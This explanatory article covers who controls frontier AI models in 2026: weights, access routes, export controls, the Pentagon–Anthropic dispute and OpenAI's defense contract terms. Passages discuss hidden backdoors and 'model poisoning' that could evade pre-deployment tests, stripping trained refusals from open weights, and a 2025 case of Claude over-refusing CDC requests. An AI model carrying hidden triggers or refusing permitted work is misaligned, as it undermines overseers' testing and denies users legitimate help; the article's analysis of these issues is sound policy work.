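# Who controls frontier AI: developers, governments and militaries

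## Frontier models, dual-use technology and the parties that claim control

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. A single model can write software, translate, summarize documents and solve mathematics problems, whereas most earlier AI systems did one job each. Private companies build frontier models and sell access to them. Governments claim authority over these models because a system that repairs a shop's website code can also help break into a foreign ministry's network. In 2026 the two sides fought over that authority in American courts, in contract negotiations and through export rules. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the balance between them as unsettled.

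The frontier is relative, so the list of frontier developers changes with new releases. In the summer of 2026, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all American developers, a clear lead. It also named Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as builders of frontier models. Which developer ranks first in December 2026 depends on the measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index that puts models from different years on one scale, and on December 3 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led it among publicly available models. The website Arena instead ranks models by the votes of users who compare anonymous answers. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first and Fable 5.2 seventh in its ranking for November 16 to 22, published by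 the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 in *AI大模型周榜* (2026), and no Chinese model reached the top twenty. Votes reflect which answers people like to read, so they are a poor guide to the abilities that worry governments. Neither ranking covers models that companies have not released.

### Weights, and how customers reach a model

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. They set the strength of the connections between the small processing units in its network, and they hold nearly everything that makes the model valuable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers produce them. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. In post-training, developers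 refine the model, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing compared with training the model, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. Custody of those files therefore matters more than possession of a factory or a blueprint would. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that no confirmed theft of weights had been publicly documented as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centers might not withstand the most capable attackers.

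Most customers do not have access to the model's weights. They type into an application, or their own software sends requests through a programming interface (API), and the developer's servers return the answer. A developer that provides its model this way can monitor how people use it, limit their rate of use, cut off their access or withdraw the model.

Other customers reach the model through a cloud company, which runs it in its own data centers. The cloud company can observe the traffic and has its own relations with the government. According to press reports summarized in The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, Amazon's cloud division alerted American officials in June 2026 to a possible way around the safeguards of an Anthropic model. The essay concludes that cloud companies may become "quasi-regulators", although they have no statutory mandate for that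 role.

Finally, a customer can hold a copy of the model. A developer may deliver one to a single client under contract, or publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, stress that a company can open a closed model later but cannot reverse that decision. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) likewise notes that the host loses its powers over any copy that someone has downloaded. The new holder can retrain the model, remove its safety features and pass it on without the developer's knowledge.

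Open-weight models trail the frontier by months. Raschka calculated that the best of them on December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had reached a score that a closed model first achieved 93 days earlier. For the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, the gap was 177 days. These figures compare general ability, and a model may lag further behind in a particular dangerous skill. Still, they suggest that restricting the companies that first had a capability may keep it scarce only briefly.

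### Dual use

Technology is dual-use when it has both civilian and military or intelligence uses. The term comes from export control. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers most of these controls, applies it to items that have civilian uses and can also be used for military purposes, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. BIS regulations also cover purely civilian items and some purely military ones, according to *“Dual use” and other types of items subject to the EAR*.

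The ability of AI models to find software flaws is an example of dual use. Large programs contain mistakes, and some of these let an outsider read files or take over the machine. If a model finds such a mistake in the code of a widely used program, the program's maker can write a patch, send it to users and wait for them to install it. An attacker with the same finding can write an exploit, a piece of code that uses the flaw to get in, and try it on every machine without the patch. The two cases involve the same search and differ only in who receives the result first and what they do next.

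Security agencies say AI can help both attackers and defenders. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre warned in April that attackers can exploit newly found flaws faster and on a larger scale with AI, and told defenders to look for ways to use it themselves (NCSC, *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026)). The Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026), which belong to the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, gave similar advice on June 22, saying that adversaries already use AI and that organizations that adopt it can detect their own weaknesses earlier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence ends in late 2025, said it remained uncertain whether attackers or defenders benefit more overall.

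A regulator can often separate the military version of a product from the civilian one by its range, purity or precision. AI is harder to divide this way than most goods on an export list. Anthropic reports that it did not train Claude Mythos, the model whose hacking ability alarmed Washington in the spring of 2026, specifically to hack. The ability came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which made the model better at both patching and exploiting flaws. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, which according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviors. But no filter can remove a model's ability to find flaws for attackers while preserving it for defenders. Anyone who wants the benefit without the harm has to control something other than the skill.

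### Four things to control

A party can control whether a company trains a model, who may access it, what they may use it for, or how it behaves when they use it. Public argument tends to lump these together under words such as "regulation" or "nationalization", although a party may have one kind of control without the others.

Use and behavior are the easiest pair to confuse. A developer's usage policy, its written rules on what customers may do with its model, governs use. Customers can break it, as they can any contract term, and the developer must then notice and respond. Behavior depends on the model's weights and the software around them. A model will usually refuse a request if its developers trained it to refuse, and comply if they didn't, regardless of what the contract allows.

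When a European defense ministry wants to plan supply routes with a model trained by a California company, control can be divided among four parties. The company decided to train the model. If exporting it requires a license, meaning the government's permission to send a controlled item abroad, the US Commerce Department decides whether the ministry may have it. The ministry's officers then choose the model's tasks within the terms of the contract, and a local software firm that retrains it on the ministry's documents determines how it answers. Each party can obstruct the others, but none can do the others' part.

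In June 2026, American policy changed one form of control over frontier AI with little change to the others. The Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, which removed them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress. Anthropic kept the weights and remained free to train the models' successors.

### A technology that began in private hands

The United States built the atomic bomb with public money. The Army ran the Manhattan Project, the government owned the main plants and was the only customer, and companies such as DuPont worked there under federal contract. By contrast, investors and paying users financed frontier AI, company employees designed it, and the state became a customer after the products were already on sale.

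In July 2025 the US Department of Defense (which the government now calls the Department of War) chose Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to help it adopt AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Each firm received a contract worth up to $200 million, according to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025). Doug Matty, the official in charge, spoke of "leveraging commercially available solutions". This fit a wider change in defense procurement. According to Chatham House, the war in Ukraine has reinforced many planners' belief that military success depends on a country's commercial technology sector as well as its arms industry.

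The state is a small customer for the largest AI developers. *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, by the technology commentator Michael Parekh (2026), puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $81 billion and OpenAI's at about $70 billion by late November 2026. A $200 million Pentagon contract, even if spent in a single year, would be about a quarter of one percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at that rate. Losing such a contract would hurt a developer mainly through its effect on other customers. Governments can apply more pressure through law and through the things the industry needs from them, which The Cairo Review lists as chips, electric power, building permits and access to foreign markets.

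After 1945, American lawmakers had to decide how much of a government monopoly to release into private hands. Private companies developed frontier AI, so lawmakers now have to decide how much those companies must give up, and the companies have shareholders, lawyers and products that the public already uses.

### The claimants and their grounds

Developers have the most immediate claim, since they made the models and hold the weights. They appeal to property and to contract, since a customer who accepts the terms of sale also accepts the usage policy. They can also appeal to free speech. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Juan Londono (2026) warns that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and puts constitutionally protected expression at risk. The free speech argument succeeds only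 to the extent that judges accept that a model, its output or its publication counts as expression.

Developers' remaining argument for control is that they understand the technology better than their regulators do, as the Council on Foreign Relations observes. Part of that advantage comes from what the companies don't disclose. Outsiders know little about how developers build and test their most advanced models, and even less about the models they use only internally, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Governments, meanwhile, hold classified threat intelligence that the companies never see. Superior knowledge is a good reason to consult developers but a weaker reason to give them the final decision. OpenAI concedes in *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules.

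The civilian executive, which in the United States means the president and the departments outside the military, claims control in the name of national security and public safety. President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety evaluations on his first day back in office, but fifteen months later his White House was preparing to vet new models, as Axios described in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. The resulting executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a voluntary arrangement for early government access and disclaims any intention to create a mandatory license. The Center for American Progress calls the arrangement voluntary in name only. Developers cannot sue to enforce the disclaimer, because under a standard clause the order creates no right enforceable against the government. In the autumn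 the White House and several leading companies added a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also voluntary, which Londono (2026) interprets as a path toward self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*.

Military and intelligence agencies argue that because officers answer for an operation and for the people who die in it, no supplier may decide which lawful operations its product will serve. The Cairo Review contrasts this with developers' wish that a model keep the values they gave it, and expects the state's position to harden as models become indispensable. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, both uses the most capable models and decides which ones need special handling. By early June it was reportedly using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Under the June order, its director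 determines which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models", the class to which the early-access arrangement applies.

Congress claims control because it makes the laws the executive must rely on. So far, the executive has relied on laws written for other purposes. Members have introduced bills, including a Frontier Act and an AI Kill Switch Act. State legislatures moved sooner, and California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares these laws. Courts make a narrower claim, since they act only when somebody sues, but they can decide whether an agency has exceeded its authority under a statute or the Constitution. In 2026, Anthropic put that question to federal judges by challenging its designation as a supply-chain risk, a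 formal finding that lets an agency exclude a vendor's products from the agency's systems and from work contractors do for the agency.

Foreign governments claim authority over what happens on their own territory, but from very unequal positions. China has its own frontier developers and, like the United States, increasingly wants a say in when they release models and to whom, as Li (2026) reports in *AI's new gatekeepers*. Most other states are customers of companies that answer to another government. Tsiphorah Fried of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, writes that the export controls of June 2026 shocked Europe by showing that the US government could interrupt its access to Anthropic's models. The Council on Foreign Relations raises the possibility that developers will themselves cut off weaker states in disputes over taxes or content moderation. A government that runs an open-weight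 model on its own computers avoids both risks, because nobody abroad can switch off its copy. The Cairo Review therefore expects each new American restriction to make open models more attractive, especially Chinese ones.

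## What a developer can still control after delivering a model

A developer's control over a model after the sale depends mostly on whose computers run it. The four usual arrangements divide control as follows.

| Where the model runs | Who holds the weights | Who sees the use | Who can change or stop it | Who installs updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
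| Commercial cloud | The cloud company has a copy | The cloud company, and the developer as far as their agreement allows | Either can cut off a customer | The cloud company, with versions from the developer |
| Classified network | The government or its contractor | The government | The government | The government or its contractor, after testing a new model from the developer |
| Published weights | Anyone who downloads them | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy, or nobody |

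### From the developer's servers to a classified network

When the June 2026 export controls took effect, Anthropic shut down access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Masnick, 2026), and customers had no copies of their own to use instead. The service also moved individual users to an older model if Fable's safeguards flagged them as likely to do harm.

In a commercial cloud, the developer shares these powers with the cloud company that stores the copy of the model and carries its traffic. Cloud companies also helped developers get onto classified networks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) traces Anthropic's head start at the Pentagon partly to a 2013 partnership between Amazon and the intelligence agencies, which helped bring classified material into Amazon's cloud. Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, says in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company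 was the first frontier developer to put models on the government's classified networks. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic's part in the deployment ends once it provides the model to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor. After that, it cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. She also wrote that the model does not change with use and that Anthropic cannot patch it the way a software company patches a program. Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before it replaces the old one.

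A developer can know nothing about how its model is used after delivery. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Other vendors may know more. A February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, and has a section on "System Oversight" that the government blacked out before release. Engineers on site could learn things about the model's use that the company would not receive over a data connection, although their security clearances would limit what they could pass on.

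### Three layers that can refuse a request

Suppose a military analyst asks a model to summarize a captured manual on nerve agents. The model may decline because its developer trained it to avoid the subject. Even if the model would answer, a separate filter that checks requests and replies can block the exchange. If the filter lets the request through, it may still violate the developer's usage policy, and the developer can warn the customer or close the account if it finds out.

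Trained behavior is the hardest of these to remove. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, Judge Gregory Katsas described how Anthropic trains Claude not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and more generally to follow a written "constitution" of principles, such as weighing helpfulness against harm. Training spreads such refusals across the model's weights, so an engineer can't remove them by deleting a line of code and has to train the model further. The developer can do this for a customer, and a customer can do it too if it has the weights, permission and skill.

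Trained refusals and filters also make mistakes. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with outside partners and the government to fix the problem. The government later cited the episode as a warning of what might happen to soldiers, but Judge Lin found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or disliked how Anthropic resolved it.

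Claude Gov shows how much a developer may change each layer for a customer. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company trained these models to work with classified material, which commercial versions may refuse to handle. Anthropic also limited the filter to giving each prompt a risk score. The filter cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. The company loosened the usage policy to allow, for example, offensive cyber operations, but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On a classified network, Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing those bans, so it relies on the customer's promise to follow them.

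A large customer can therefore have the filter switched off and bargain over the rules. But the trained layer stays with the model wherever it is used, and it works even when the developer is absent.

### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon tried to change that layer at OpenAI. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported on contract records that The Intercept obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. Update P00003 to OpenAI's 2025 contract, which is heavily redacted, calls for a version of the company's technology with "minimal refusal rates".

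A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines, for instance in a set of test prompts. A developer can lower it by removing filters or by training the model further on examples in which it complies. A clause on refusal rates goes further than permission to use a model for any lawful purpose, because it covers how often the model will do what officers are allowed to ask. At a July hearing in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, a government lawyer said the Pentagon had never asked Anthropic for a special model and wanted only to use the product without the company's outside limits (Parloff, 2026). The OpenAI records suggest that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for more.

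OpenAI denies that it ever agreed, and its spokesperson said that the Pentagon proposed the language in an early draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the final contract leaves it out. The evidence on whether OpenAI agreed conflicts. The Intercept had asked for final contracts only, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. A separate document, signed by both sides on February 6, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded version of P00003 that day. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the text with the clause was the executed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. A Pentagon spokesman later said that the phrase appears in no current contract with OpenAI, as reported in 凤凰网's *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI，对军事指令“拒绝率最低”* (2026). That statement doesn't rule out an earlier contract that contained the phrase.

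### Could a vendor sabotage a model in use?

The Pentagon said it feared more than refusals from Anthropic. In a memorandum dated March 2, 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with the company, wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation. He also warned of hidden backdoors and of "drift", meaning that the model could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. On March 17 he told the court it was "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would change the model or shut it off.

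Michael did not explain how they could technically do this. Anthropic replied with a sworn statement from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector business, who said that the company has no access to a model once it is running on a national security system. A deployed model does not change on its own, so it cannot drift either. Ramasamy has an obvious interest in the matter, but the government offered nothing to rebut him and relied on his description of the Pentagon's testing for its own argument. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command was using Anthropic's technology in its bombing campaign in Iran, including to identify targets, after the Pentagon had announced its ban on the company. Claude's continued use at the height of the dispute fits Ramasamy's account, but it does not prove that Anthropic was unable to stop it, since the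 company may not have tried.

By March 24 Michael had dropped the claim about a shutoff and wrote only about updates. Government lawyers warned of "model poisoning", in which Anthropic might build something harmful into the next version and deliver it in the normal way. At the July hearing, as Parloff recorded, the Justice Department's James Harlow said the army can take a rifle apart to check that it meets the specification, but nobody can inspect a frontier model like that. He argued that because the Pentagon needs the latest models, each update gives the vendor another chance to slip in an undisclosed restriction. Michael Mongan, for Anthropic, answered that this is true of every frontier developer, and that a real saboteur would have accepted all the contract terms and kept quiet.

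The later argument is technically sounder than the one it replaced. The Pentagon tests new models with prompts that imitate real tasks and compares the answers with baselines and human responses, and Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. But the tests cover only the situations testers think of, so a model built to misbehave on one rare input could pass them all. The argument's weakness is that it applies to all suppliers. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other opaque model, and it never explained in its record why its own tests would fall short.

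The remaining issue was the company's intentions. The government inferred hostility from Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms, its statements to the press, and a question one of its executives had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. The government produced no evidence that Anthropic had tried to interfere with that operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that he did not object to the use. Two federal courts later disagreed on whether the government's fear was reasonable.

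### What the Pentagon buys

Harlow's rifle also differs from a model in who owns it. The Pentagon owns the rifles it buys and can repair, modify and fire them without asking the manufacturer. But if it licenses a model, it only gets permission to use a copy on stated terms, and the developer still owns the weights. Unless the license says otherwise, the Pentagon may not retrain the model or give it to one of the developer's competitors to improve.

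The Pentagon has learned from aircraft that owning a machine may not be enough to control how it is maintained and upgraded. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* cites a 2006 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The report found that the Army and the Air Force lacked rights to technical data for several systems, including the C-17 and F-22 aircraft, and so had less freedom to change their maintenance plans and save money. The Pentagon usually seeks rights to the data it needs to install, operate and maintain equipment and to train its users, but these rights do not normally cover upgrades. In the past it bought upgrades from the original manufacturer, which gave the manufacturer a monopoly on that work.

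In August 2025 the Pentagon published a strategy for acquiring intellectual property in AI programs. Trope explains that the Pentagon needs rights to use, maintain, repair and upgrade an AI system throughout its life, with or without the original developer's help, depending on what the two sides negotiate. Even broad rights might be of little use for a frontier model, because upgrading one also requires the weights in usable form, suitable training data, a great deal of computing power and skilled people. The Pentagon also has less bargaining power than when a manufacturer builds an aircraft to its order, because it did not pay to develop these models.

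After delivery, a developer cannot switch off the installed model, but it can still exert strong pressure by declining to supply the next version. An old model loses value quickly when rivals release better ones. The customer may also need the developer's support in the meantime. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in February that the Pentagon would break with Anthropic, he also said the company would continue its services for up to six months.

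### Published weights

A developer that publishes its weights gives up nearly all of this control, since anyone who downloads them can leave out the filter and train away the refusals. The license may still forbid certain uses, but the publisher can enforce it only after learning of the breach, identifying the user and finding a court with jurisdiction over them. Releasing a new version doesn't replace the old one either, because existing copies keep working.

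States also lose most of their control when a developer publishes a model. Before publication, a government has to stop one company, usually one with offices and money on its territory. Afterwards it can order websites to remove the files, prosecute people at home who misuse them, and forbid its own agencies and contractors to use the model. None of these measures affects a copy on a computer in another country. The government can still influence hardware, since the largest models need expensive chips that are harder to hide and copy than a file. That influence weakens as developers find ways to get the same ability out of smaller models.

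A vendor can't cut off a foreign ministry that runs a downloaded model, but the model may still contain behavior that its publisher hid there, which is the problem Harlow described. The ministry has the complete file, but nobody can reliably detect hidden behavior by reading the billions of numbers in it. The ministry has to look for it by testing the model, as the Pentagon must with an update from Anthropic.

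## Contracts: company usage limits against "any lawful use"

Elon Musk's company SpaceX began providing its satellite internet service, Starlink, to Ukraine in February 2022, two days after Russia invaded. A Ukrainian minister had asked for it on Twitter. Ukrainian troops came to depend on it to communicate and steer drones. Because SpaceX could set the areas where the terminals worked, a private company decided where the Ukrainian army had a connection.

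Accounts differ on how Musk used that power. In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones against the Russian fleet in Crimea, and they lost their connection near the coast. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography *Elon Musk* that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage there. Musk replied that coverage had never been on and that he had refused an urgent request to activate it. Isaacson accepted the correction. Musk also said that American sanctions barred SpaceX from serving Crimea without government approval.

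The reports about Kherson are more serious because they concern a service that troops were already using. Reuters reported in July 2025, citing three people familiar with the order, that Musk had coverage cut in parts of southern Ukraine during a counteroffensive in late September 2022, and that at least a hundred terminals went offline. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not say what was wrong with it.

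In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones. Four months later the Pentagon announced that it had bought Starlink service for Ukraine under its own contract, but kept the terms secret. A customer with such a contract can bargain for coverage in specific areas, which Ukraine could hardly do while it relied on donated terminals and SpaceX's own rules.

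A supplier can also withdraw, as Google did from Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video. After thousands of its employees protested against the program in 2018, Google decided not to renew its contract and pledged not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that pledge in 2025. The program continued with other suppliers, and Claude now runs inside Palantir's Maven Smart System (Tillipman, 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*).

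### How a usage policy binds a government

A usage policy binds a government only if a signed contract includes it. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman explains that the limits depend on how the agency buys the model. If the agency buys it as an ordinary commercial product, federal rules start from the vendor's standard terms, including its usage policy, and the agency has to bargain for broader use. An agency that orders through the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing office, inherits the limits GSA accepted in its master agreement. The Pentagon made its July 2025 awards as "other transactions", which fall outside the ordinary procurement rules, so the Pentagon and the companies could agree on any terms.

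Contractors routinely restrict how the government uses their products. But an AI developer often has no direct contract with the government for the most sensitive work. Anthropic's platform partners, such as Palantir, agreed to its usage policy, but the military's own commitments depended on those partners' contracts with the Pentagon.

GSA's *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions*, a March 2026 draft for civilian agencies, would make the government's clause prevail over a vendor's commercial terms wherever the two conflict. The draft would also bar AI systems from refusing work because of a vendor's "discretionary policies", according to Tillipman.

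### What a vendor can do about a breach

If an agency breaks a usage limit, the vendor's remedies come late. Under an ordinary federal contract, a contractor normally has to keep working during a dispute and claim money afterwards. The statute governing such disputes does not apply to other transaction agreements, so a vendor with one of those has only the remedies it negotiated. A vendor may have a right to terminate, but Tillipman points out that the forbidden use will already have happened by then. A government that depends on the product may also try to compel the vendor to continue.

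A vendor can sue for copyright infringement if the government exceeds its license, but it can only win money. The Navy had a license for 20 people at a time to use Bitmanagement's software. A tracking program was supposed to enforce the limit but didn't, and the software ended up on more than 429,000 Navy computers. A court awarded Bitmanagement $154,400, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. US*. Judge Stark (2025), in *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States*, upheld the sum on appeal. IP Update reports that another software company, 4DD, argued that the rates in its license entitled it to between $3 billion and $5 billion, but it received about $12.7 million. In both cases the judges set the awards by estimating what the parties would have agreed to in a hypothetical negotiation.

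Both companies could at least count unlicensed copies. An AI developer that objects to a single forbidden use of a licensed copy may have no copyright claim, and it would struggle to calculate damages for the breach. A usage limit therefore works mainly because officials choose to keep their agency's word or because the developer can block the use technically.

### From the 2025 awards to Anthropic's refusal

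The Pentagon did not object to company limits at first. In June 2025, OpenAI said its new defense contract required users to follow its usage policies, which still forbade weapons development, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security*. Anthropic already had limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare when the Pentagon gave it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

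According to more than 400 pages of records obtained by The Intercept, the four developers that won Pentagon awards in July 2025 agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". All four contracts run for two years and provide for a two-way exchange of information. The developers were also to hold exercises to forecast the risks of future models. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the dangers of their own products.

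The dispute began that fall, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform meant for the department's three million military and civilian personnel. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses" by the department, its contractors and their subcontractors. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. From December 4, Amodei and Under Secretary Michael exchanged arguments and draft clauses by email.

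Hegseth made the demand a general rule on January 9, 2026, when he ordered officials in a strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026) to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by July 8. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and he wanted the latest models in service within 30 days of public release. Defense One (2026) explained that AI would then have to meet only the legal standard for any use of force. Tillipman argues that "usage policy constraints" can include filters and trained refusals as well as contract terms.

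Anthropic defended its two exceptions on different grounds. Amodei wrote in his February 26 statement that fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human, might one day be critical to national defense, but that frontier models were not yet reliable enough to run them. The Pentagon had not accepted his offer to work together on reliability. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company never tested Claude for either excluded use. Its warning about weapons therefore rested on what it knew of the model's failures in other work.

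On surveillance, Amodei argued mainly that the law was out of date. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of any person's life. Anthropic also feared that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. A better model could remove that concern, but the law would still be out of date.

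Pentagon officials objected more to a vendor setting any limits than to these two in particular. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Judge Lin quotes the department's position that no company may "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". Michael told reporters that a company could not sell AI to the department and then stop it from doing the department's work. He later said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at the December 4 meeting to call them in real time if it needed an exception to either ban. He described this as a demand for an "approval role" in operations.

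Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its usage policy. Still, Michael had a fair point about the phone call, because an officer in the middle of an operation might have had to wait for a company's answer. His point has less force against a fixed ban, because officers know about it in advance and can use another tool.

At a meeting with Amodei on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto. Still, removing Claude could take the Pentagon months, according to a Defense One report cited in Fortune's *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official* (2026).

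Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience accede to their request". He also offered to help move the Pentagon to another supplier. Hegseth announced the designation the next day.

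### The terms OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

Hours later, OpenAI announced an agreement to deploy its models on classified networks. It published several clauses in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added more on March 2, after employee protests and a user boycott. The published terms compare with Anthropic's February position as follows.

| Subject | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's published terms |
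|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful uses, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | The model may not independently direct them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information; since March 2, no intentional domestic surveillance either |
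| Other high-stakes decisions | No separate exception | The model may not make them where the same authorities require human approval |
| Domestic law enforcement | No separate exception | Only as the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts police work by the military, and other laws permit |
| Pentagon intelligence agencies | May use Claude for foreign intelligence | Need a new agreement |
| Technical checks | None by Anthropic on classified networks | OpenAI runs filters in the cloud, and its cleared staff take part |

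The same comparison is not possible for Google and xAI. When The Intercept published its findings in September, it was still waiting for the government to release records of the two companies' work on classified networks. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every developer, but that request does not show whether the others accepted them.

PrivacySavvy's *Pentagon Signs AI Deals With Google, Amazon, and OpenAI Raising Privacy Fears* reports that in May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. Given Hegseth's memorandum, these agreements probably permit any lawful use, though they may also contain further limits, as OpenAI's February agreement does. While explaining OpenAI's deal to employees in March, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he assumed that xAI, a competitor, would offer to do whatever the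 government wanted.

### Whether OpenAI's limits go beyond the law

OpenAI says its contract rules out autonomous weapons, but the clause does so only where some other rule already requires human control. According to *All Lawful Use*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, only Pentagon policy, chiefly Directive 3000.09, specifically regulates autonomous weapons. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which doesn't always require a person to approve each attack. If the Pentagon decides that a weapon meets this standard, the clause gives OpenAI no separate ground to object.

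The Pentagon can also rewrite its own directive. OpenAI says this would not matter, because the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". Howard and Versweyveld (2026) conclude in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that OpenAI's reading appears to be wrong, based on 150 years of Supreme Court precedent and the standard treatise on American contract law. Washington Technology finds some support for OpenAI in the contract's reference to the version of the directive dated January 25, 2023, but says the answer depends on language the company has not published. The date helps OpenAI less than it seems to, because it appears in a sentence on testing weapons before use, while the sentence on human control refers to policy without any date.

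The difference began to matter in practice in June, when President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). If OpenAI is right, the Pentagon must still follow the 2023 standards whenever it uses OpenAI's models. Otherwise, it can loosen the contract's limit on weapons by changing its own policy.

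A clause that only repeats the law still has some value to the vendor. OpenAI generally could not sue over a violation of somebody else's constitutional rights, but it could claim that the government had breached the contract. OpenAI says it could then terminate the contract.

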